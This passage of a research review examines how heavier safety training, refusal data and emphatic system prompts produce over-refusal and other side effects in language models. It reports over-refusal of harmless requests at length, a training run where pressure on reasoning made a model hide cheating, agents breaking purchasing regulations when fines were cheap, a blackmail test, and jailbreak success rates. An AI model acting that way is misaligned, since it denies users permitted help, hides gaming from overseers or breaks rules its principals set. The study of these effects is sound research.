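Refusing is better whenever q is above 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should refuse when harm is more likely than not. With λ = 9, it should refuse when the probability of harm is above 10 percent, and with λ = 99, when it is above 1 percent. A heavy penalty therefore makes a model refuse some harmless requests even if its risk estimates are perfectly calibrated. At the same λ, it can avoid those refusals only by getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

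A penalty also acts only on what the grader can detect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. In that run, the pressure made the model mention cheating less often, while signs of cheating in its solutions became more common.

### Learning the word instead of the harm

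If every training request containing "kill" ends in a refusal, the word alone perfectly predicts the right answer. The model has no examples from which to learn the difference between "kill a person" and "kill a process."

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains how the refusals spread. When training makes an answer more likely for one prompt, it also makes that answer more likely for other prompts, roughly in proportion to a similarity score. The score measures how similarly a change in the weights affects the model's outputs on the two prompts.

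Suppose a model starts with a 1 percent chance of refusing any request, and training raises the log-odds that it refuses a harmful one. Suppose the log-odds also rise 60 percent as much for a harmless request that uses the same alarming words, and 10 percent as much for a request about baking bread.

| Push on the harmful request (log-odds) | Harmful request refused | Harmless lookalike refused | Bread request refused |
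|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 36% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 97% | 55% | 2.2% |
| 12 | 99.9% | 93% | 3.2% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 99% | 4.8% |

Going from 8 to 12 raises refusal of the harmful request by 3 points and refusal of the lookalike by 38, because refusal of the harmful request is already near its ceiling while refusal of the lookalike is rising fastest. In the experiments, safety training raised the defense rate of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, above 90 percent, but the models then refused more than 20 percent of prompts that only seemed toxic.

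*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the standard test for this problem. It has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, such as figures of speech ("kill time") and violence in video games. Another 200 prompts are harmful versions of these, changed as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". A model that responds only to words like "kill" will treat both versions alike.

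Llama 2 70B, with no system prompt, fully refused 14 percent of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 15.6 percent. It declined to help a user beat their partner at checkers. An early Mistral chat model refused almost none, but it complied with more of the unsafe prompts than any other model. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 percent of the harmless prompts and complied with only one unsafe prompt. Most of its mistaken refusals concerned the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals of harmless prompts to "lexical overfitting", meaning oversensitivity to particular words.

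Refusal rates from different tests aren't comparable. OR-Bench-Hard-1K, which *FalseReject* (2025) uses alongside its own test, consists of prompts selected because models often reject them. A model will look more cautious there than on a test whose prompts weren't selected that way.

### From 100 to 2,000 safety examples

The best-known early study of how the amount of refusal data affects models is *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 general instructions plus 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. GPT-3.5 generated the safe answers, most of which were refusals.

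When trained without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked. Adding only 100 safety examples began to lower its harmfulness scores, and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered them substantially. With 2,000, about 9 percent of the training data, more than half of the model's answers to 50 harmless XSTest prompts were overly cautious.

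Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed across all seven amounts. Accuracy stayed between 76.9 and 77.3 percent on BoolQ, a reading test, and between 79.3 and 79.8 percent on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. A team that tracked only these scores and harmfulness would have seen no reason to stop adding examples.

Bianchi and colleagues also found that models trained to refuse questions such as "How do I break into a house?" complied more often with commands to write a guide to breaking into a house than models trained on such commands did. So relying on a request's wording can lead a model to comply with harmful requests as well as refuse safe ones.

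### Refusals with and without reasons

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and separated the stock phrase in a typical refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") from the reason that follows. They fine-tuned four models on general instructions and 256 to 2,048 safety examples, in which the refusals contained the phrase, the reason or both. The table shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered.

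| Model | Safety answers contain | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Phrase only | 48 | 32 | 24 | 16 |
| | Phrase and reason | 39 | 37 | 36 | 35 |
| | Reason only | 71 | 75 | 71 | 70 |
| Mistral 7B | Phrase only | 56 | 48 | 43 | 41 |
| | Phrase and reason | 49 | 48 | 47 | 43 |
| | Reason only | 75 | 71 | 71 | 68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Phrase only | 50 | 40 | 42 | 40 |
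| | Phrase and reason | 44 | 34 | 43 | 42 |
| | Reason only | 68 | 68 | 60 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Phrase only | 31 | 28 | 24 | 20 |
| | Phrase and reason | 37 | 39 | 36 | 34 |
| | Reason only | 65 | 66 | 55 | 54 |

(All seven published figures for Qwen with 1,024 phrase-only examples are identical to Llama's, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.)

Phrase-only training could make Llama only slightly safer after 256 examples, because the model by then complied with just 3 percent of the requests in one set of harmful prompts and 2 percent in another. With 512 examples it complied with none in either set, and with 2,048 it complied with 1 percent and none, respectively. Between 256 and 2,048 examples, the share of harmless prompts it answered fell from 48 to 16 percent, including a large drop between 256 and 512.

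For harmless prompts, the judge counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer or ethical caution, even if the model then supplied the information. Outright refusals were probably rarer than the table suggests, but the same judge scored every row, so the rows are still comparable.

Training on reasons alone made the models much more willing to answer harmless prompts, but somewhat less safe. With 512 examples, Mistral complied with 12 percent of one of two sets of harmful requests, compared with 2 percent after phrase-only training. With 2,048 examples, no reason-only model complied with more than 4 percent of either set. Reason-only training protected better against jailbreaks than phrase-only training did. With 256 examples, attacks on Llama succeeded an average of 20 percent of the time across four tests after reason-only training, compared with 25 percent after phrase-only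 training.

One-sentence reasons worked about as well as long ones, so the length of the answers doesn't explain the difference. Naming the requested act did help. With 256 examples, Llama answered 80 percent of harmless prompts when the reasons named the act, such as by saying that counterfeiting money is illegal, and 66 percent when they referred only to "this kind of behavior". Moving the stock phrase from the beginning of the answer to the end raised the share of harmless prompts it answered from 39 to 60 percent. The position may matter because a model that opens with "I'm sorry" is committed to refusing before it has written anything about the request.

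Kim and Kim also tested the developers' own chat versions of the same models:

| Released model | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful AdvBench requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93% | 13% |

The released Llama answered 85 percent of the harmless prompts, compared with 16 to 48 percent for the phrase-only versions, and was only slightly less safe. These are small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about over-refusal in the strongest models of late 2026. But they show that the steep decline in the phrase-only rows comes from a crude training method and isn't an unavoidable result of making a model safe.

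### What the refusals are mixed with

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests whether harmless examples can reduce the damage. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on jailbreak prompts, then repeated the training with the same prompts in the same order, interleaved with an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks.

| Measure (8B model) | Refusals only | With harmless prompts |
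|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks, hardest prompts used in training | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| Successful jailbreaks, random prompts used in training | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| Plain harmless prompts refused | 32–36% | 14–17% |
| Harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks refused | 74–84% | 30–51% |

The amount of refusal data was the same in both columns, so the number of refusal examples alone doesn't determine the side effects. The harmless examples also weakened the protection a little, as jailbreaks succeeded more than twice as often, though from a low starting rate.

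More harmless training data isn't always better. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), researchers extracted the cues that accompany refusals in the harmful training data and used them to build 248 harmless examples. Training on these examples reduced over-refusal more than training on about 22,000 general instructions. General instructions, such as recipe requests and essay questions, give a model little evidence that a word like "kill" can be used harmlessly.

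The trade-off is milder in reasoning models. According to *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), training on 1,000 safety examples instead of 100 greatly reduced successful attacks, slightly increased over-refusal and left reasoning accuracy unchanged. Here too, including harmless examples significantly reduced over-refusal, and attacks still succeeded only 4.0 to 7.3 percent of the time.

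Training a model to refuse requests on one subject can also make it refuse harmless requests on others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. After four passes through the data, the model refused 85 percent of such requests, up from 9 percent, and its rate of unsafe answers on broader tests fell from 26.3 to 0.1 percent. But its rate of refusing harmless requests on XSTest, which is mostly not about politics, rose from 2 to 74 percent. Much of the apparent safety probably came from a general tendency to refuse anything alarming.

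Developers who fine-tune a finished model for a new task often add safety data so that it keeps refusing harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compared several ways of preserving safety. Models trained with two methods that add safety data refused up to 16.1 and 23.5 percent of safe prompts, compared with 3 percent or less for a method that adds none.

All of these results are trade-offs, but *DataRx* (2026) reports a case in which safety itself got worse. The researchers fine-tuned models on grade-school mathematics mixed with varying shares of safety data. A small share of examples from the Aegis dataset made successful attacks much rarer, but attacks succeeded more often as the share of examples from BeaverTails grew. The researchers suspect low-quality or noisy examples. If they are right, a larger share taught the models more of the wrong behavior, and the remedy is to replace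 the data, since using less of it would only reduce the harm.

### One harmful request in a thousand

The value of extra caution depends on how rare harmful requests are, as with the clamp on Phi-3 Mini. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and stronger training raises the refusal rate from 95 to 99 percent for harmful requests and from 2 to 6 percent for harmless ones.

| Refusals per 1,000 requests | Before | After | Change |
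|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 1 harmful request | 0.95 | 0.99 | +0.04 |
| Of the 999 harmless requests | 19.98 | 59.94 | +39.96 |

The refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests both rise by 4 percentage points. If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, the model refuses about 40 more harmless requests per 1,000 and only 0.04 more harmful ones, which is 999 additional wrong refusals for each additional right one. The share of refusals that are justified falls from about 1 in 22 to about 1 in 62.

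The stronger training can still be worthwhile if the harm it prevents is severe enough. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a user 10 cents' worth of time and annoyance. Over a million requests, the 39,960 additional wrong refusals cost $3,996, and the stronger training stops 40 more harmful requests, at about $100 each.

| Average harm prevented per request stopped | Total benefit | Benefit minus cost |
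|---|---|---|
| $1 (an insulting poem) | $40 | −$3,956 |
| $100 (help with a small fraud) | $4,000 | +$4 |
| $10,000 (help with a dangerous pathogen) | $400,000 | +$396,004 |

The last figure could represent a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $10 billion. Such estimates are very uncertain, but the conclusion would be the same if either the probability or the damage were off by a factor of 50.

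The benefit includes only harm that the refusal prevents. If a fraudster can rephrase the request or find the same text with a search engine, the $100 benefit shrinks and the stronger training becomes a net loss. A wrong refusal can also cost more than 10 cents. If refusing a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds costs $10, the break-even point rises from about $100 to about $10,000.

The rarity of harmful requests matters as much as their severity. If one request in ten were harmful, the same training would stop 4 more harmful requests per thousand and block 36 more harmless ones, or 9 harmless requests for each harmful one.

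### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

So far, the model has had only two choices, to answer or to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI argue that limiting the model to these choices is the real problem. They compare two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model, which had been trained to refuse, gave full instructions when the request read like an engineering problem but refused when the wording sounded more suspicious. More refusal training might have made o3 refuse the engineering version, but it would also have made it refuse people who run legal firework displays.

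Their alternative judges the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. These invented scores show how the reward works for a risky request:

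| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General overview without operational detail | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A bare refusal is safe but gets a low reward, so training pushes the model toward higher-scoring answers. One weakness, shown in the last row, is that extra helpfulness can make up for a mild violation because the scores multiply. Squaring the safety score would lower that reward to 0.44 and give the safe overview the highest reward. Developers therefore still have to choose how quickly the safety score falls as an answer becomes more dangerous, which sets the strength of the intervention.

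To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same amount of safety training but different rewards. They gave both versions about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a reasoning model grade four answers to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4.

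That last gain comes partly from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. The human evaluation is more convincing. Reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts, mostly without knowing anything about OpenAI's policy or which model had written which answer.

| Comparison | Training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
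| Controlled | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair of models provides better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, which differ in many ways besides safety training. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, though its failures on those requests were probably less severe.

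Unsafe answers also became less severe in the released models. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5's. For the most dangerous subjects, this drop in severity may matter more than a small change in the number of unsafe answers.

The approach also changes the calculation in the last example. If a wrongly suspected user gets a useful overview instead of an apology, the mistake might cost 2 cents instead of 10, which would lower the break-even harm from about $100 to about $20 and justify more caution. But Yuan and colleagues compared the two rewards at only one amount of safety training, so their results don't show whether safe completions also get worse with more of it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives.

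### The Gemini image generator

In February 2024, Google launched a feature that let its Gemini app create images of people, and paused it about three weeks later. According to the company's explanation (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*), Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't produce only one ethnicity.

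Raghavan writes that the tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests for a specific kind of person or a particular historical setting. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

The statement gives no refusal rates and doesn't explain how the tuning worked, so it is impossible to tell whether weaker tuning would have been enough. It probably wouldn't have been for the historical images, because it would have made the errors less frequent but also reduced variety among the football players, where Google wanted it. The model needed to recognize when variety was appropriate, much as a model trained to refuse needs to recognize when "kill" is harmless.

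## Emphatic system prompts

Giving a model more refusal training requires access to its weights. A company that builds a product on another company's model usually writes rules into the system prompt instead. When the model doesn't follow a rule, the company can word it more forcefully, changing "Use the search tool for current events" to "CRITICAL: You MUST use the search tool for current events", and may repeat the line later in the prompt.

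The strength of a prompt's emphasis has no unit of measurement. A writer can increase it by using capital letters, choosing stronger verbs, repeating the rule, widening it ("if in doubt, search") or adding a threat, and these changes may not all affect a model in the same way.

Models respond to some emphatic words individually. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) compared sentences containing "must" or "have to" with versions that used weaker words such as "recommend" or "consider". Language models were much less likely to read the weaker versions as obligations, even when the context created one.

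In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) capitalized the part of a text that was relevant to the answer and put the rest in lower case, changing nothing else. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the model's attention to the capitalized part (the weight it gives those tokens when it computes the next one) by about 2 percentage points and its accuracy by 1.85 points. Capitalizing the whole text raised attention to the same part by only 1.16 points, so some of the effect depends on contrast. In models that reason before answering, accuracy typically changed by less than half a point. The experiment capitalized relevant text rather than instructions, so it doesn't show that models obey capitalized rules more often.

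### When a tool triggers too often

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did. Forceful instructions written to make an older model use a tool may therefore make these models use it too often. Anthropic recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". It also warns that "If in doubt, use [tool]" causes too many tool calls, even though that wording has no capitals.

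The same emphatic wording can improve one model's behavior and worsen the next model's, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model calls a tool whenever its estimate of the tool's usefulness is above a threshold. The estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 2 for requests that need the tool and 0 for requests that don't. Emphatic wording lowers the threshold by 1 in the older model and by 2 in the newer, more responsive one.

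| Model and wording | Threshold | Tool used when needed | Tool used when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, plain | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Older model, emphatic | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Newer model, plain | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Newer model, emphatic | −1 | 99.9% | 84% |

Emphasis was a reasonable fix for the older model. In the newer one, the same sentence creates a trade-off, raising tool use by 16 points where the tool is needed and by 68 where it isn't.

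The advice to soften aggressive language names only Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Anthropic has released several generations since. The guide tells developers to treat advice about a named model as measured on that model and to retest it before applying it to another. For newer models, the warnings are about specific instructions that developers carry over. Opus 5 checks its own work without prompting, so old instructions to verify make it check too much. Anthropic says to delete them rather than reword them. Fable 5.1 uses less formatting than its predecessors, so a long block of rules against bullet points can remove structure the content needs.

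Anthropic still uses emphatic wording. The guide's sample prompts include "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points" and an instruction that the model "MUST read the file before answering". The guide gives no tool-use rates for the two wordings, so readers can't check its advice, though Anthropic has access to a lot of internal testing.

### Cutting Claude Code's instructions

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), by Thariq Shihipar, describes one revision more fully. It reports that the company removed over 80 percent of the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5.

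Anthropic removed absolute rules from the old prompt, including instructions to write no comments by default, never to write comment blocks longer than one line, and not to create planning documents unless the user asked. It had accepted that these rules would be wrong for some requests because older models often wrote incorrect comments without them. In the new prompt, Anthropic tells the model to write code that reads like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". Anthropic also deleted repeated instructions and examples of tool use, and moved the directions for code review and verification into separate files that the model opens when it needs them.

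When Anthropic's staff read transcripts of their own use of Claude Code, they found that a single request could include conflicting instructions from the system prompt, the user and other instruction files. For example, one instruction was to leave documentation "as appropriate" and another was "DO NOT add comments". According to Shihipar, Claude could generally work out what the user wanted but had to think harder to do so.

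Anthropic judged the revision by its own coding evaluations, which showed no measurable loss. This result is good evidence that the newer models didn't need most of the old text for those tasks. It doesn't show that the old text did harm, since the scores apparently didn't rise either. It also doesn't isolate the effect of emphasis, because Anthropic changed rules, examples, repetition and the location of instructions together. And an average coding score is a poor test of rules meant to prevent rare disasters. Shihipar gives file deletion as one reason for the original strong guidance, and a model could delete a user's files once in 10,000 sessions without visibly changing that score.

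### A safety prompt for Phi-3 Mini

Researchers have tested safety prompts more openly. O'Brien and colleagues, who clamped refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, also tried a system prompt that advised the model to consider safety before responding. In a third condition, they kept that prompt and adjusted 64 of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, to give the prompt more weight. All figures are percentages.

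| Measure | No prompt | Safety prompt | Safety prompt with added attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 91.6 |
| Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 56.4 |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6 | 55.2 | 71.5 |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 29.4 | 67.7 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 56.3 |

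On XSTest, the prompt made the model refuse 12 more of the 200 unsafe requests and 84 more of the 250 safe ones. The tradeoff was better on Wild Guard, where refusals rose by about 11 points on unsafe requests and 12 on safe ones. Unlike clamping, the prompt left exam scores almost unchanged, so a team that tracked only accuracy and unsafe requests would have missed the added refusals of safe requests.

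The third column is the closest test here of emphasizing a prompt without changing its words. Refusals of single requests rose again, for both safe and unsafe prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than they had with no prompt. For malware, the success rate was 79.8 percent with no prompt, 7.8 percent with the prompt, and 96.8 percent with added attention to the prompt. This is a reversal on those attacks, and broken output probably doesn't explain it, since an attack has to produce harmful content to succeed. Perhaps heads that attend to the system prompt attend too little to how the conversation is developing. But the intervention also lowered the MMLU score by 12 points, so it disturbs the model in ways that capital letters presumably don't.

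In 2023, Röttger and colleagues similarly found that Llama 2 refused more of the harmless XSTest prompts with its default safety prompt than without it.

### More refusals or better judgment?

A prompt that raises refusals could be making a model better at recognizing danger, or just quicker to refuse. Signal detection theory separates the two. If H is the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and F is the share of safe ones, then

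d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means that refusals distinguish unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily. In the tool example, d′ is 2 in every row and only the threshold moves.

By this measure, the safety prompt made Phi-3 Mini's refusals less discriminating. Its d′ fell from 1.76 to 1.42 on Wild Guard and from 2.10 to 1.68 on XSTest. With added attention, d′ fell further on both.

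*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied the same analysis to 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It tested system prompts with eight priorities, such as refusing harmful requests or asking clarifying questions. Each prompt had three versions: a vague one, an explicit one that stated when to apply the rule, and an explicit one that also gave a default for uncertain cases, such as refusing when unsure. The last two columns convert the paper's averages back into approximate refusal rates.

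| Version | d′ | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.435 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit with a default | 2.41 | 0.363 | 80% | 5.8% |

The models became steadily more inclined to refuse, but the differences in d′ were small enough to be due to chance. The shift in c appeared in 12 of the 13 models. The tradeoff was much milder than in Phi-3 Mini, with about one extra refusal per hundred safe requests for every five extra refusals per hundred unsafe ones.

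These versions differ in content as well as force, so the experiment is closer to a test of specificity than of emphasis. Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested the three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each, and the automatic judge agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 answers from those models.

### One rule in several wordings

A cleaner test keeps the rule the same and changes its wording. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks. It required the comment "# @tracked" below the first line of every Python function the agent added or changed. The first of four versions was direct and began "Add the comment", the second added a reason, the third began "If you add or modify a Python function", and the fourth said never to add or modify a function without the comment. The table shows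 the percentage of sessions in which the agent followed the rule for every function.

| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The absolute wording was by far the worst for Sonnet 5. For Opus 5, the gap between "never" and the direct form was small enough to be due to chance. Giving a reason, which Anthropic recommends, helped gpt-oss-120b but lowered Sonnet 5's compliance by 22 points.

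Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence per style, and the sentence with "never" also contains "without", a second negative that makes the required action harder to work out. Their results therefore don't show that "never" weakens rules in general.

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested models on equivalent instructions that required an exact count. One "avoid" wording scored 20.5 points below the positive wording, but another scored almost as well as the positive wording, and "never" fell in between. In a follow-up with nine models, a positive instruction lost 18.2 points when the target came late in the sentence, almost as much as the worst "avoid" wording lost. Sentence structure could therefore explain much of what looks like an effect of prohibition.

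These experiments each compare two to six wordings, which often differ in more than emphasis. None tests one rule at many levels of emphasis, from a mild request to repeated capitals, while measuring both compliance and side effects.

### Does forbidding something make it likelier?

People told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, and some researchers have looked for the same effect in language models. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports this rebound effect after instructions of the form "do not mention X". It measured the probabilities models gave to words rather than full written answers, and it acknowledges that real safety rules are more complicated than a ban on a word.

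*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used 2,500 prompts that strongly suggest one word, such as a question about the capital of France, each with an instruction not to use that word. The instruction lowered the word's probability when the model obeyed, but lowered it much less or not at all when the model failed. This pattern mostly reflects instructions that were too weak to suppress a very likely word, rather than instructions that backfired. The paper opens by claiming that more emphasis makes the forbidden word more likely, but comparing successes with failures can't establish that.

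The paper also weakens the popular explanation that naming a forbidden word makes the model say it by drawing attention to the word. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90 percent of failures, but also in 93 percent of successes.

### Why emphasis can overshoot

The simplest explanation is that models follow the rule literally. An absolute rule applies to every case its wording covers, including those its writer never considered. "Never write multi-line comment blocks" is sensible for a ten-line script but harmful for an intricate algorithm. A model that follows the rule loosely may make an exception for the algorithm by accident, while one that follows it reliably won't. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as reading prompts literally and thoroughly, and its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends stating the desired outcome and constraints, then letting the model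 choose how to get there.

Conflict between rules is harder to assess. The model may follow the more emphatic rule even when the other fits the case better, and if every rule is in capitals, the capitals no longer show which matters most. Anthropic's transcripts show that such conflicts occur in practice. However, Tsuchida and colleagues cite a May 2026 experiment by McMillan in which neither conflicting rules in a coding agent's instruction file nor the file's length changed how often the agent complied. Both findings could be true if conflicts make the model work harder without usually changing what it does.

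The third candidate is wording that developers tuned to an older model, as in the tool example. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instruction files from earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its work. It also says that a brief instruction is as effective as a list of every unwanted habit. The Decoder quotes Shihipar saying that the new models "want a smaller system prompt". These are again a vendor's observations, and they concern tasks where the model's own judgment is good, which developers can't assume for every safety rule.

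### When a model ignores a rule

Some models follow a rule more often when the system prompt states it forcefully. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The cheapest supplier with a required environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without one charged $2,800. The system prompt either said that state regulation "now requires" certified suppliers or stated neutrally that a regulation covered such purchases. The table gives the percentage of choices that complied for six of the models.

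| Model | Command | Neutral statement | Command with a small fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 40 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 32 | 48 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 19 | 62 |

With 25 attempts per setting, differences of 10 or 20 points mean little, but several of these are much larger. The neutral statement, as the paper quotes it, is also less clear about what the regulation requires, so the command may have helped partly by adding information. A separate test that varied a single verb avoids most of this problem. When the regulation was said to "recommend" certified suppliers instead of "expect" them, compliance by Grok and DeepSeek fell sharply.

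Adding a threat to a command can reduce compliance. In the last column, the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the amount the company would save by breaking the rule. Gemini's compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent, then returned to 100 when the prompt described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine. Some models' compliance apparently depends on the price of a violation once the prompt states one. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centers, where parents collected their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine.

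The researchers also tested adding a blunt instruction to the system prompt, "you must follow all applicable laws and regulations regardless of user request". It raised Grok's compliance by 76 points but GLM's by only 7, averaged over nine kinds of pressure from employees and over prompts with no fine or a small one. The instruction was least effective against urgency. When an employee cited a deadline and the prompt mentioned a small fine, no model complied more than 9 percent of the time without the instruction. With it, Qwen recovered to 100 percent, while DeepSeek, MiniMax and Gemma stayed at zero. Okamoto and colleagues recommend sending rushed requests like these to a human reviewer.

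## Why the curves bend: the cases compared

The phrase "stronger was worse" covers several different results. The table compares the main cases from the earlier sections by the shape of the response curve and the strength of the evidence.

| Case | Setting turned up | Measured | Shape | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bas and Novak, character traits | Steering coefficient | Trait score | Rise, then reversal or breakdown | Moderate: 50 behaviors, but one model, layer and judge |
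| Taimeskhanov and colleagues, concept words | Steering coefficient | Probability of single tokens | Reversal for most tokens | Strong: a proof for a simplified model and tests on 11 real ones |
| Tang and colleagues, preventative steering | Coefficient during training | Harmful requests that succeed | Possible reversal in one model | Weak: one training run per setting |
| O'Brien and colleagues, refusal features | Clamp value | Refusals, exam scores | Trade-off, then breakdown | Strong for two small models |
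| O'Brien and colleagues, safety prompt | Attention to the prompt | Multi-turn attacks that succeed | Reversal | Weak: one model, three conditions |
| Gemma 3 blackmail test | Coefficient of an emotion vector | Blackmail rate | Breakdown | Strong for the breakdown, weaker for the benefit of calm |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues, obeying the system prompt | Steering coefficient | Rule-following | Breakdown with one vector, plateau with another | Strong for the breakdown |
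| Gao and colleagues, best-of-n | Number of candidates | Gold score | Reversal | Strong, but a reward model stood in for people |
| Shen and colleagues, jailbreak training | Training pressure (lower β) | Attacks resisted, general ability | Trade-off | Moderate: four values of β |
| Bianchi and colleagues, Kim and Kim, refusal training | Number of safety examples | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests | Trade-off | Strong: similar results in several models |
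| Anthropic and others, emphatic prompts | Force of the wording | Tool use, rule-following | Trade-off in some models, mixed results in others | Weak: few wordings compared |

Most of the safety interventions involve trade-offs. But the shape of a curve doesn't show what caused it, and a curve can have more than one cause.

### Pushing activations out of range

Strong steering or clamping may move activations outside the range that the model's later layers learned to handle, which could explain much of the damage. This can't explain the decline under best-of-n, which doesn't change the model, and it probably doesn't explain the decline under system prompts, which are ordinary input.

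Distance alone can't explain the damage, because in the Gemma blackmail test a calm push broke far fewer outputs than random pushes of the same size. Direction also affects the kind of damage. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) describes a strong push after which 94 percent of the words were connectives such as "So" and "Therefore". Pushes in random directions didn't produce that kind of text.

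A fair test has to match the size of the push, and equal coefficients don't ensure this. Braun found that the activation differences between paired examples have similar lengths across datasets, but the steering vectors averaged from them do not, because differences that point in conflicting directions cancel. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measures the size of a push as

η = |α| × length of the steering vector / typical length of the activations

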